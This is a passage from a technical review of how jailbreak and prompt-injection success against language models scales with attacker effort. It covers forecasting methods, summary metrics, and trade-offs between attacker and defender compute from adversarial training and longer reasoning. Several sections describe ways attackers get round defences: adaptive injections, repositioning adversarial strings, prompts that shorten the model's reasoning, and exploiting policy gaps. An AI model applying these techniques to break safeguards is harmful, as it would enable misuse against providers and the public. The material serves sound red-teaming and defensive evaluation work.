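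Biroli compared forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts, all based on at most 100 variations of each request. On two Qwen models, the trap model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and almost 2 on the larger one. However, the trap model was fitted to 300 responses for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, which is three times the budget it was predicting. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, when fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so there is little evidence about which shape fits the largest current systems.

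Some data don't fit any single smooth curve. Feng and colleagues checked whether the Beta distribution fitted the counts in their twelve combinations, and it passed in nine. In the other three, either the result was borderline or too many requests had success probabilities near 0 or 1, which suggests two separate groups of requests. One of these three had the largest forecasting error of the twelve, 6 percentage points.

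Defences can create such groups, for example when a filter blocks every copy of a repeated prompt. Feng and colleagues describe how to add a share π of unbreakable requests to the model:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α))

This curve levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%. In the example with 40% success at 100 attempts, if 30% of all requests are unbreakable and α is 0.3 for the rest, the forecast for 1,000 attempts falls from 70% to 55%, and predicted success cannot exceed 70% at any budget.

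π is hard to estimate. When *Depth, Not Breadth* tested the SAGE defence with 100 attempts per request, 33 of 100 requests remained unbroken on Llama-3.1-8B, 78 on Qwen2.5-7B and 85 on Gemma-2-9B. Some of these may be unbreakable by that attack, but a request with a 0.1% chance of being broken per attempt would also survive 100 attempts about nine times out of ten. The two cases produce almost the same test results but very different forecasts.

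### Forecasting from the most successful prompts

The methods described so far concern the hardest requests. A developer may instead want to know whether any of a very large number of prompts will get harmful help from the model. This depends mostly on the few prompts that work best. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how to predict how well those prompts will work from a much smaller sample of prompts.

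One way to predict success beyond the tested budget is to first measure how likely each prompt is to produce the harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. Someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific output without generating it, and so can measure probabilities too small to find by sampling. The next step is to rank the prompts and see how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that −log(p) should follow a power law in the number of prompts, where p is the highest probability for any prompt.

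Suppose the best of 100 prompts succeeds one time in a million, and the best of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. Then −log(p) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best of 10,000 will succeed 0.2% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly have produced no successful attacks.

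Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in each sample. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts in the sample.

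A factor of ten is a large error, but developers can still use these forecasts to anticipate a failure that didn't appear in the test. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated many responses to each prompt and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt's success probability would exceed 50%.

SABER predicts how many harmful requests in a set will succeed if the attacker keeps trying each one, whereas Jones and colleagues predict how well the best of many prompts will work, or whether any will succeed if the attacker sends each once. Their method could be useful when an attacker has one goal and many ways of wording it, because a rare wording that works very well may not appear in a small test. But it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, which isn't true if attackers change their wording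 after each refusal.

### Checks before trusting a forecast

The most direct way to check a forecast is to leave some larger budgets out of the fit and see whether the model predicts attack success at those budgets. A tester with 1,000 stored attempts per request can fit the model to 100 of them and compare its forecast with the measured ASR@1000. It's best to compare the predicted and measured shares of unbroken requests as a ratio as well as in percentage points, because a large relative error can look small when ASR is near 100%.

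A tester who has made only 100 attempts per request can check the forecast with fewer responses by making more attempts at only some of the unbroken requests. In the example with α = 0.3, half the unbroken requests should break by 1,000 attempts. The tester could pick 20 of them at random and make up to 900 more attempts at each, stopping at the first success that a person confirms. This takes at most 18,000 responses, and about ten of the requests should break. If only two do, there are probably more unbreakable or extremely hard requests than the forecast accounts for. If 18 do, the curve is steeper than the fitted power law, and the forecast is too low at larger budgets as well.

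If every attack on a request has failed, the log of attempts may help explain why. If a filter blocked every attempt with the same message, a different attack is more likely to help than more repetition. If the model wrote a different refusal each time, a later success is more plausible. After 3,000 failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three (a 95% upper bound), so calling a request unbreakable requires some knowledge of how the defence works.

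How far a forecast extends beyond the tested budget matters too. Hughes and colleagues checked predictions at ten times the fitted budget or slightly less. Feng and colleagues also checked them at twenty times, predicting ASR@1000 from 50 attempts with an average error of 2.3 percentage points. Biroli went to a hundred times, and Jones and colleagues to just under a thousand times the number of prompts. None of these studies tested a forecast from 100 attempts to a million. A tester who needs one should at least calculate it with several curve shapes and report the range.

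A forecast can also fail because the attack changes. The fitted α describes one attack on one model, with one judge and one set of requests. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random text changes. When they also put a long series of example dialogues before each request, they needed 274. Even an accurate forecast for the plain attack could have overstated the number of attempts an attacker needed more than twentyfold.

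*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found an even larger effect for prompt injections against AI agents that browse the web. With one attempt per task, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks. An attacker who could revise them over as many as 64 attempts succeeded on 65% of the tasks. Repetition alone can't account for this increase, because 64 independent attempts with a 0.49% chance each would succeed on only 27% of tasks, even if all the tasks were equally hard. Differences in difficulty between tasks would lower that figure.

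The starting rates were also a poor guide to which agent was safest. Sonnet 5's rate was 2.05% with the original injections, higher than GPT-5.5's, but 31% against the adaptive attacker, much lower than GPT-5.5's. Kimi K2's rate rose from 0.59% to 95%. No curve fitted to the fixed injections could have predicted these results, so testers need to fit a separate forecast for an adaptive attack, using complete runs of that attack.

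## Summarising a curve in a few numbers

A test of ten models with three attacks produces thirty success-budget curves. To rank the models or fill in a table, testers usually reduce each curve to one or two numbers. Most summaries give the same ranking when one curve lies above another at every budget, but if the curves cross, the choice of summary can decide which model looks safer.

Which of two systems is safer can depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. In a hypothetical example, 30% of harmful requests to system A succeed on the first attempt and the rest never succeed, while every request to system B has an independent 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt. With one attempt per request, the attacker succeeds far more often against A. By the 18th attempt, the attacker has succeeded on more requests against B, and after 100 attempts the success rate is 87% against B and 30%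 against A.

### Area and average calls

The area under a curve is the sum of its success rates at every budget up to the cap, which is the largest budget in the test. Dividing the area by the cap B gives the curve's mean height:

mean height = (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@B) / B

The curve's mean height over budgets from 1 to B is a number between 0 and 1 with no unit. It equals the chance of breaking a random request when the attacker's budget is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to B. Real attackers' budgets probably aren't distributed this evenly, and curves with very different shapes can have the same mean height.

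The mean height does not show a curve's shape, so *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) also reports the budget at which the curve has made half of its total rise. The attacker in this paper tries to fool a program that checks whether a security test has found a real weakness, and the budget is the share of the evidence that the attacker may write. This half-way budget shows where the curve climbs, but the success rate at that budget differs between systems. It is 5% for a curve that rises from 0 to 10%, and 45% for one that rises from 0 to 90%.

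Testers can also report the average number of calls per request, counting calls up to the first success, or the full cap if the request fails. He et al. use a cap of 100, and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses a cap of five. This average can be calculated directly from the curve, so it is not a separate measurement of the attacker's effort.

The attacker makes a first call on every request. They make a second call only where the first failed, which is a share 1 − ASR@1 of the requests. They make a third only where the first two failed, a share 1 − ASR@2, and so on up to call B. Adding these shares gives

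average calls = 1 + (1 − ASR@1) + (1 − ASR@2) + … + (1 − ASR@(B−1))

= B − (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@(B−1))

The sum in the last line is the area under the curve up to B − 1. At a given cap, the average number of calls and the area therefore give almost the same information, so reporting both adds very little.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained small models to assess where a conversation is heading before answering, and their results illustrate the formula. An automated attack allowed up to ten attempts per request used an average of 9.2 on their version of Qwen3-8B. By the formula, the success rates at budgets of one to nine attempts must add up to 0.8, an average of about 9%. That fits the measured rates of 5.8% after three attempts and 10.0% after five.

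The formula can also reveal problems in how calls were counted. Failed requests contribute (1 − ASR@B) × B calls to the average. For one attack capped at 100 calls, He and colleagues report a 3% success rate and an average of 61.4 calls, but the failed requests alone should bring the average to at least 97. Perhaps some searches ended early and the average used their actual length.

An attack can rank above another on average calls but below it on final success. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP averaged 16.2 calls and Best-of-N averaged 27.4, but Best-of-N had broken more requests by the hundredth call.

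### How the cap and the axis change the ranking

These are the area and average-call figures for the two invented systems:

| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean height, cap of 20 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Mean height, cap of 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Average calls, cap of 20 | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Average calls, cap of 100 | 70.3 | 43.4 |

With a cap of 20, A looks less safe than B by both measures, even though the attacker has already broken 33% of the requests on B. With a cap of 100, B looks much less safe. The order of the mean heights reverses at a cap of 37. A mean height is therefore nearly meaningless unless the cap is reported with it, and a tester who chooses the cap after seeing the curves can choose which system looks safer.

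The area under the curve also depends on whether the budget axis is linear or logarithmic. On a linear axis from 1 to 100 attempts, the range from 10 to 100 takes up about nine-tenths of the width, so the area mostly reflects large budgets. On a logarithmic axis, that range takes up only half the width, because every tenfold increase gets the same space. The average height over the logarithmic axis is 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B, which reverses their order again even though the data and the cap are the same.

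A logarithmic axis makes sense when the tester doesn't know the attacker's budget to within a factor of ten, because it gives each order of magnitude equal weight. But it has no zero, so the tester also has to choose where it starts. One attempt is a natural start for calls, but dollars and FLOPs have no natural start. Suppose an attack never works below $1 and works on half the requests from $1 to $100. On a logarithmic axis ending at $100, the curve's mean height is 0.5 if the axis starts at $1 and 0.25 if it starts at one cent.

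### The budget needed for a chosen success rate

A threshold budget is the smallest budget at which the success rate reaches a chosen level. Against system B, an attacker needs 35 attempts per request to reach 50%. That figure stays the same whether the test stops at 50 attempts or 1,000, and a reader can compare it directly with the number of attempts an attacker can make.

Password researchers adopted a similar measure because it is much easier to estimate. Bonneau (2012), in *The Science of Guessing*, studied the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. Older measures of guessing difficulty covered the whole distribution of passwords, and no realistic sample was large enough to estimate them. Bonneau instead measured the guessing needed to reach the attacker's desired success rate. Jailbreak tests have the same problem with very hard requests. The average number of attempts needed to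 break every request may depend mostly on a few that no attack in the test broke, while the budget needed to reach 50% success doesn't depend on them.

A threshold budget describes only one point on the curve. Attack success reaches 25% after one attempt against system A and after 15 against system B. It reaches 50% after 35 attempts against B, but never reaches 50% against A. If an attack doesn't reach the threshold, the result is censored, and the tester should write "more than 100 attempts" instead of "infinity".

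### Cost per success

Miah and colleagues summarise effort and success together by dividing the average budget per request by the success rate:

cost per success = average budget / ASR

Calls per success is the total number of calls the attacker makes across all requests, divided by the number of requests on which the attack succeeds. Against system B it is 50 whatever the cap on calls per request, because each call has a 2% chance of success. Against system A it is 3.3 with a cap of 1, 48 with a cap of 20 and 234 with a cap of 100. An attacker who understood A would give up on each request after one failure and average 3.3 calls per success. The larger figures mainly measure how long the tester kept trying requests that could not succeed.

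Miah and colleagues compare defences by dividing the cost per success on the defended model by the cost per success on the undefended one. They tested seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, using 120 requests for each attack. Their own defence multiplied the cost per success by 3.1 for the least affected attack and by 121.9 for ICON, the most affected.

The multiplier of 121.9 depends on very few successes. ICON makes up to six attempts per request. It broke 104 of 120 requests (86.7%) on the undefended model and two of 120 (1.7%) on the defended one. The fall in successes accounts for a factor of 52, and the rise in attempts per request for only about 2.3. With three successes instead of two, the multiplier would have been about 81, and with one, about 244. A 95% interval for two successes in 120 runs from about 0.2% to 5.9%, which puts the multiplier between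 roughly 35 and 1,000. The defence clearly works well against ICON, but there are too few successes to tell whether it raises the number of attempts per success fortyfold or several hundredfold.

Every summary of attack results also leaves out how much a safeguard harms ordinary use. A variant of the same defence cut one attack's success rate to 0.8%, compared with 20.8% for the main version. But it also refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in one test set, compared with 7.0% for the main version.

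### Success discounted by effort

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the success rate but give less credit for late successes. Their reason is that each extra call to the target gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A failed request scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the test allows. The average over all requests is the discounted success rate. A success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one at the very end scores 0.8.

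Because K is divided by N, the discount depends on the cap. A success after 20 extra calls scores 0.8 if the test allows 20 and 0.999 if it allows 250, although the provider has had the same number of chances to notice the attack. Menon and Cheng don't derive the 0.2 or the square from any measured chance of detection, so a different discount would be just as defensible. Even the maximum discount is small, so with a cap of 100, system B scores 0.84 and system A 0.30, almost the same as their plain success rates.

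Their experiments used 100 requests and three older open models with 7 billion parameters. They gave GCG up to 250 steps, PAIR up to 20, and a single-step persuasion attack one:

| Target | GCG, plain and discounted | PAIR, plain and discounted | Single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 54.0%, 45.3% | 17.0%, 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral | 46.0%, 39.0% | 31.0%, 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr | 53.0%, 45.1% | 60.0%, 48.0% | 60.8% |

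PAIR's discounted rate is exactly 0.8 times its plain rate on all three models. That can happen only if every success received the largest possible discount, including any that came on an early call. This is consistent with Menon and Cheng's statement that PAIR used its full budget of 20 iterations in these experiments. PAIR's discounted rate therefore does not show when the attack succeeded. To measure that, Menon and Cheng would need to stop PAIR at its first success, or at least record when it came.

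For GCG, K is the step that produced the string most likely to work, by the search's own score. The results imply that this step typically came nearly 90% of the way through the 250 steps. Each GCG step runs the target on many candidate strings, so GCG and PAIR steps take very different amounts of effort.

### Compute to 50% risk

Ehghaghi and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to summarise curves measured in computation. Their "risk-compute curves" plot the success rate within a given number of steps against the average computation spent per request up to that step, estimated at two FLOPs per parameter per token. From each curve they take a threshold budget (the compute needed to reach 50% risk) and the area under it, which they divide by the largest average compute to get a figure they call average efficiency.

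They tested ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They used GCG, PAIR and a template attack that picks at random from eight fixed disguises. Each attack had at most ten steps per request, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds. These are the results for nine of the models on the 200 HarmBench requests. Each cell gives the average TFLOPs to 50% risk, followed by the success rate after ten steps:

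| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
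| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The four Tulu rows are successive stages in training one model. The model was hardest to break after the first stage, when it learned from example answers, and later training made it easier to break. The success rates show the same pattern, so the computation mainly adds a sense of scale.

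Measuring compute adds more when comparing model sizes. As models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against high-compute attacks but very little against low-compute ones. The template attack's success rate after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%, which supports the second part of their conclusion.

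The 2.8-fold figure also depends on counting the judge's computation, which made up nearly all of the total for a template attempt on the smallest target and stayed about the same when the target grew. If the attacker read the answers instead of using a judge, each response from the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 15 times as much computation as one from the smallest target. The larger model also took more attempts, so the total would rise more than 15-fold. GCG's rise would be larger too, but the contrast between the attacks would be much less striking.

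The last two rows compare a model with a version trained further to refuse harmful requests. Under PAIR, their curves cross, because the safety-trained version was easier to break at low compute but harder beyond a certain point. The safety-trained version does better on both the compute to 50% risk and the final success rate, so neither number shows the crossing. GCG broke the safety-trained version more often than the original at every level of compute. The researchers suggest that its training used prompts in natural language and so didn't prepare it for GCG's odd strings.

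An average over all requests can also hide weak spots. For the safety-trained model under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold across kinds of harm, from cybercrime (the least) to harassment (the most). By the efficiency measure, the extra training made cybercrime and illegal activities easier targets.

Ten steps is a very short test for GCG, which often runs for 500, so "Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps were too few. The threshold also means that a small change in success rate near the cap can turn a finite figure into an infinite one. Templates broke exactly 50% of requests on the second Tulu model, which gave it a figure of 52.4 TFLOPs. At 49%, the entry would have been infinity. Small differences in compute also need caution. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded equally often against the last two Tulu stages, at about 480 and 490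 TFLOPs. The paper describes the gap of 11 TFLOPs as notable, although each figure has a margin of error of more than 20.

### Two puzzles in the compute figures

The paper's tables give average efficiency in risk per TFLOP, which doesn't match its definition as the area under the curve divided by the largest compute. A success rate has no unit, so the area is in TFLOPs. Dividing it by compute, also in TFLOPs, gives the mean height of the curve, which has no unit.

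The efficiency in the table seems to be the final success rate divided by the average compute used, which differs from the written definition and is the inverse of Miah and colleagues' cost per success. Against the Tulu model after preference training, GCG succeeded on 52% of requests in ten steps and passed 50% at an average of 521 TFLOPs, so its average compute over all ten steps must have been close to 521 TFLOPs. Dividing 0.52 by 521 gives 0.0010, the tabulated value. The appendix repeats the unit without giving another formula. The mistake may be only in the written definition, and the researchers' code would show which calculation they ran.

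Success per TFLOP favours attacks that use little compute, even if their success rate soon stops rising. The strings that GCG found on a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached only 15% success on Qwen3 8B, but their efficiency was 0.0049. That is almost five times the efficiency of the GCG attack that succeeded on 52% of requests on the Tulu model. An attacker who needs one particular answer may care much more about the 15% ceiling than about efficiency.

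The totals also seem too low. At the stated average of about 2,000 input tokens, the 8-billion-parameter judge uses 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 TFLOPs per response. Since the judge reads every response, any attack would need at least about 30 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. Three of the template figures are below 14 TFLOPs, and the lowest, 8.2, would cover only about 500 judge tokens.

According to the appendix, the judge saw at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the response. That is around 600 tokens of English, plus a few hundred for the instructions, so 2,000 tokens looks too high. The GCG totals also imply inputs about a quarter as long as the paper states. Some of the lengths may be in characters rather than tokens, since English text has about four characters per token. If all of them are too high by the same factor, the ratios between models are unaffected. The absolute TFLOPs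 are too uncertain to convert into dollars.

### Average spending and spending caps

The horizontal axis of a risk-compute curve shows the average compute an attacker uses per request, which is less than the most they must be ready to use on any one request. Against system B, for example, an attacker must allow up to 35 attempts per request to break half the requests, but uses 25 on average because they stop once a request breaks.

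The cap can exceed the average by much more at higher success rates. When the success rate reaches a level s, a share 1 − s of the requests has used the whole cap, so the average is at least (1 − s) times the cap. The cap can therefore be at most twice the average at 50%, but up to ten times the average at 90%. For example, if 89% of requests break on the first call, 1% on the hundredth and 10% never, reaching 90% takes a cap of 100 calls, but the average is about 12.

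The average number of queries or amount of compute used per request is the right figure for someone attacking many requests, because it predicts the total they will use. An attacker who wants one particular answer, or whose account allows a fixed number of calls per day, needs to know the cap per request. The axis label should make clear which of the two the curve uses.

The mean height of a curve is also hard to compare between models, because an attack stops using compute once it succeeds. If the tabulated efficiencies are success per TFLOP, ten steps of the template attack used an average of about 17 TFLOPs per request on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 56 on the Tulu model that was hardest to attack, so the means for those two curves would cover very different ranges of compute.

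### A minimum set to report

The curve itself should always appear, with its cap, because readers can work out any of the other summaries from it. For tables and headlines, success rates at two or three fixed budgets and one threshold budget are usually enough. For the two invented systems, they would look like this:

| Figure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 30% | 2% |
| ASR@10 | 30% | 18% |
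| ASR@100 | 30% | 87% |
| Attempts per request to reach 50% | more than 100 | 35 |

These four rows show that the curves cross and which attacker should prefer which system. If the tester later extended the test to 1,000 attempts, the only change to these figures would be that "more than 100" would become "more than 1,000". In contrast, mean height, average calls and cost per success would each change for at least one system.

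Testers should choose the budgets and the threshold before the test, with particular attackers in mind. At least one budget should be small, since a table that gave only the ten-step result would have hidden the crossing under PAIR. The threshold depends on the harm. Fifty per cent is convenient for comparing models, but a developer worried about weapons may care about the budget at which even 5% of requests succeed. With 200 requests, that is only ten successes, so testers who use a low threshold need either to enlarge the test set or to report a wide interval around the estimated budget.

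## How attacker compute and defender compute trade off

Developers, like attackers, can use compute to improve their results. They can train the model for longer on examples of attacks, or let it reason for longer before it answers. Either can shift the whole curve that plots attack success against attacker compute. A tester can measure this shift by running the same attack on several versions of a safeguard that differ only in how much compute the developer used.

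### The exchange rate

Suppose a developer saves copies of a model after 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of safety training. The tester attacks each copy with the same requests and plots the success rate against the attacker's compute. The tester then picks a success rate, say 10%, and reads from each curve how much compute the attacker needed to reach it. In this invented example, the attacker needs 100, 140, 200 and 280 units, so each doubling of safety training multiplies the compute needed by about 1.4.

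On a graph with logarithmic scales, these points lie close to a straight line with slope

s = log(A₂/A₁) / log(D₂/D₁)

where D₁ and D₂ are two levels of defender compute, and A₁ and A₂ are the amounts the attacker needs at those levels. Here s is about 0.5. Other slopes give these exchange rates:

| Slope | Attacker's increase when the defender doubles | When the defender spends ten times as much |
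|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 32-fold |

When the attacker and defender both double their compute, the attack success rate stays the same if the slope is 1 and rises if the slope is below 1. At a slope of 0.5, ten doublings on both sides give the attacker 32 times the compute needed for the original success rate.

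Defence can still help when the slope is below 1. At a slope of 0.5, a company that uses 100 times as much compute on defence raises the compute an attacker needs tenfold. That might stop a hobbyist, though probably not a government.

The tester has to run a new attack search against each copy. If the tester finds strings on the weakest copy and reuses them on the others, the slope will look too steep, because a real attacker would search against the copy they were targeting.

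### Adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this slope on small open models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned the Pythia family into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks had a definite right answer, such as whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one, which avoids most of the problems with judges. They used three attacks that add a string to the input: GCG; BEAST, which builds the string token by token from the best candidates so far; and a baseline that tries random strings.

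Making a model bigger didn't reliably protect it. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the success rate.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They strengthened the attack from 8 GCG steps to 64 as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

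Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. The slope of attacker compute against adversarial training compute was below 1 for every model size they studied, so attackers gain when both sides double their compute. They plot the slopes but don't state their values, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for any particular exchange rate.

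The trade-off was more favorable to the defender for larger models. They needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. They also took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

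The models they tested were far from that point. On their graph, adversarial training takes roughly 0.01% to 1% of the compute used in pretraining, the model's original training on general text. Attacking one input takes roughly a hundred-millionth to a millionth of the pretraining compute. Pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. With round figures from the middle of those ranges, the developer uses 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for adversarial training and the attacker uses 2.3 × 10¹⁴ on each input. At a 2% success rate, the attacker has to try about 50 inputs per success, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The compute used for the defence would therefore be enough for about 200 successful attacks.

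The developer trains the model once, while every attacker spends compute on their own attacks. Whether defence takes more compute in total than attack therefore depends on the number of attacks as well as the slope.

The defender gets less protection from the same compute when the attack differs from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained the models against adversarial strings at the end of the input. The larger models kept most of their protection when the string was nine-tenths of the way through the input, but no model was reliably protected when it was at the beginning. An attacker can therefore avoid much of the protection by moving the string to the beginning.

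The slope also describes only one way of using the defender's compute. Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to generate training examples, and that a method that works on the model's internal representations might improve the slope. They also tried a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, but BEAST got past it on a sample of inputs. They left combinations of safeguards to future work.

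### The slope depends on the target success rate

Howe and colleagues chose 2% as the success rate, and another choice could have given different slopes. How much the choice matters depends on the shape of the attacker's curves. In their experiments, attack success rose roughly in a straight line on a particular pair of scales:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b are constants for a given model and attack. The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10^a. Going from 2% to 50% raises the odds 49-fold, which takes 49 times as much compute if a is 1 and 2,401 times if a is 0.5. The speaker in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on these experiments, points out that the lines for larger models start lower and rise less steeply, so each further gain against them takes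 more compute.

If more defender compute moves such a line sideways without tilting it, the exchange rate between attacker and defender compute is the same at every success rate. But the line also implies that enough compute will bring the attacker's success rate close to 100%. Wang and colleagues ran attacks based on optimisation, repeated rewriting of the prompt, sampling many candidates, and genetic search, which combines and mutates prompts. They fitted each record of success against FLOPs with a saturating exponential, a curve that can level off at a lower success rate.

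The simplest textbook curve of this kind is

success = L·(1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the attacker's compute, L is the ceiling, and C₀ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. A defence can increase C₀, which makes every success take proportionally more compute, or lower L, which makes some success rates unreachable. In the next invented example, the developer doubles the defence's compute, and the ceiling falls from 80% to 60% while C₀ stays the same:

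| Target success rate | Attacker's compute before, in units of C₀ | After | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 1.79 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 2.08 | out of reach | no finite value |

The defence made a 70% success rate impossible for this attack, but a tester who measured only at a 2% success rate would conclude that the defender had gained little protection for the compute it used. The 2% figure is more relevant if a single success could do great harm, and much less useful for assessing an attacker who needs the attack to work on most requests. It is safer to calculate the slope at two or three success rates.

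Wang and colleagues also looked into why prompt-based attacks tended to use compute more efficiently than optimisation. They treated each rewriting of the prompt as an optimisation step, compared the two kinds of update from the same starting point, and found that rewriting made better progress. Prompt-based attacks were also among the stealthiest. Success depended strongly on the attacker's goal, with misinformation typically easier to elicit than other harms, so the trade-off between attacker and defender compute for one kind of harm may not hold for another.

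### Longer reasoning

A developer can also use compute each time the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason in text before answering. They varied how much reasoning they requested and did not train the models against the attacks in the study.

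The experiments also varied the attacker's effort, in units that suited each attack. One attack fills the prompt with examples of the model misbehaving, and its budget is the prompt's length. In another, a second model proposes attacks and uses its failures to try again, up to 25 times. For other attacks, the budget is the number of optimisation steps or the number of instructions planted in a web page. The results are plotted as grids, with the amount of reasoning by the defending model on one axis, the attacker's effort on the other and the attack success rate shown by colour. Because the axes use different units, a slope taken from a grid can't be compared directly with those for adversarial training.

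On tasks with clear rules, longer reasoning made attacks much less successful. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. When the attacker filled the passage with examples, adding more examples raised the success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings as reasoning increased.

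Attacks sometimes succeeded more often at first as the model reasoned more. When the attacker tried to make the model output the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest level of reasoning, probably because the model wasn't reasoning enough to follow the attacker's instructions. A tester who compared only the two lowest levels would have concluded that reasoning weakens the safeguard.

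More reasoning almost always improved the score against 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that it helped against the attacker that learned from its failures, which succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They attributed this to ambiguity in the rules. The attacker would remove the obvious bad intent and ask for general information on the topic, which the model's policy allowed, but the judge still counted the answer as help with the original request.

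This explanation is plausible, since a model can't apply a rule it doesn't have, however long it thinks. But an answer that helps the attacker is just as harmful whether the model misapplied its policy or the policy had a gap. An evaluation of misuse should therefore count these successes, once someone has checked that the answers are useful.

OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, then tried the prompts found at the other levels:

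| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, but each average is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of working, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 1.1-fold to 3.7-fold. The differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance. Even a real doubling would be a modest obstacle for someone who can make hundreds of attempts.

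Attackers may also be able to change how much the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and so become easier to attack, although it worked less well on o1-preview. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case. In some of those cases, the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. Testers should therefore log how much reasoning the model actually did, because it may not match the requested level.

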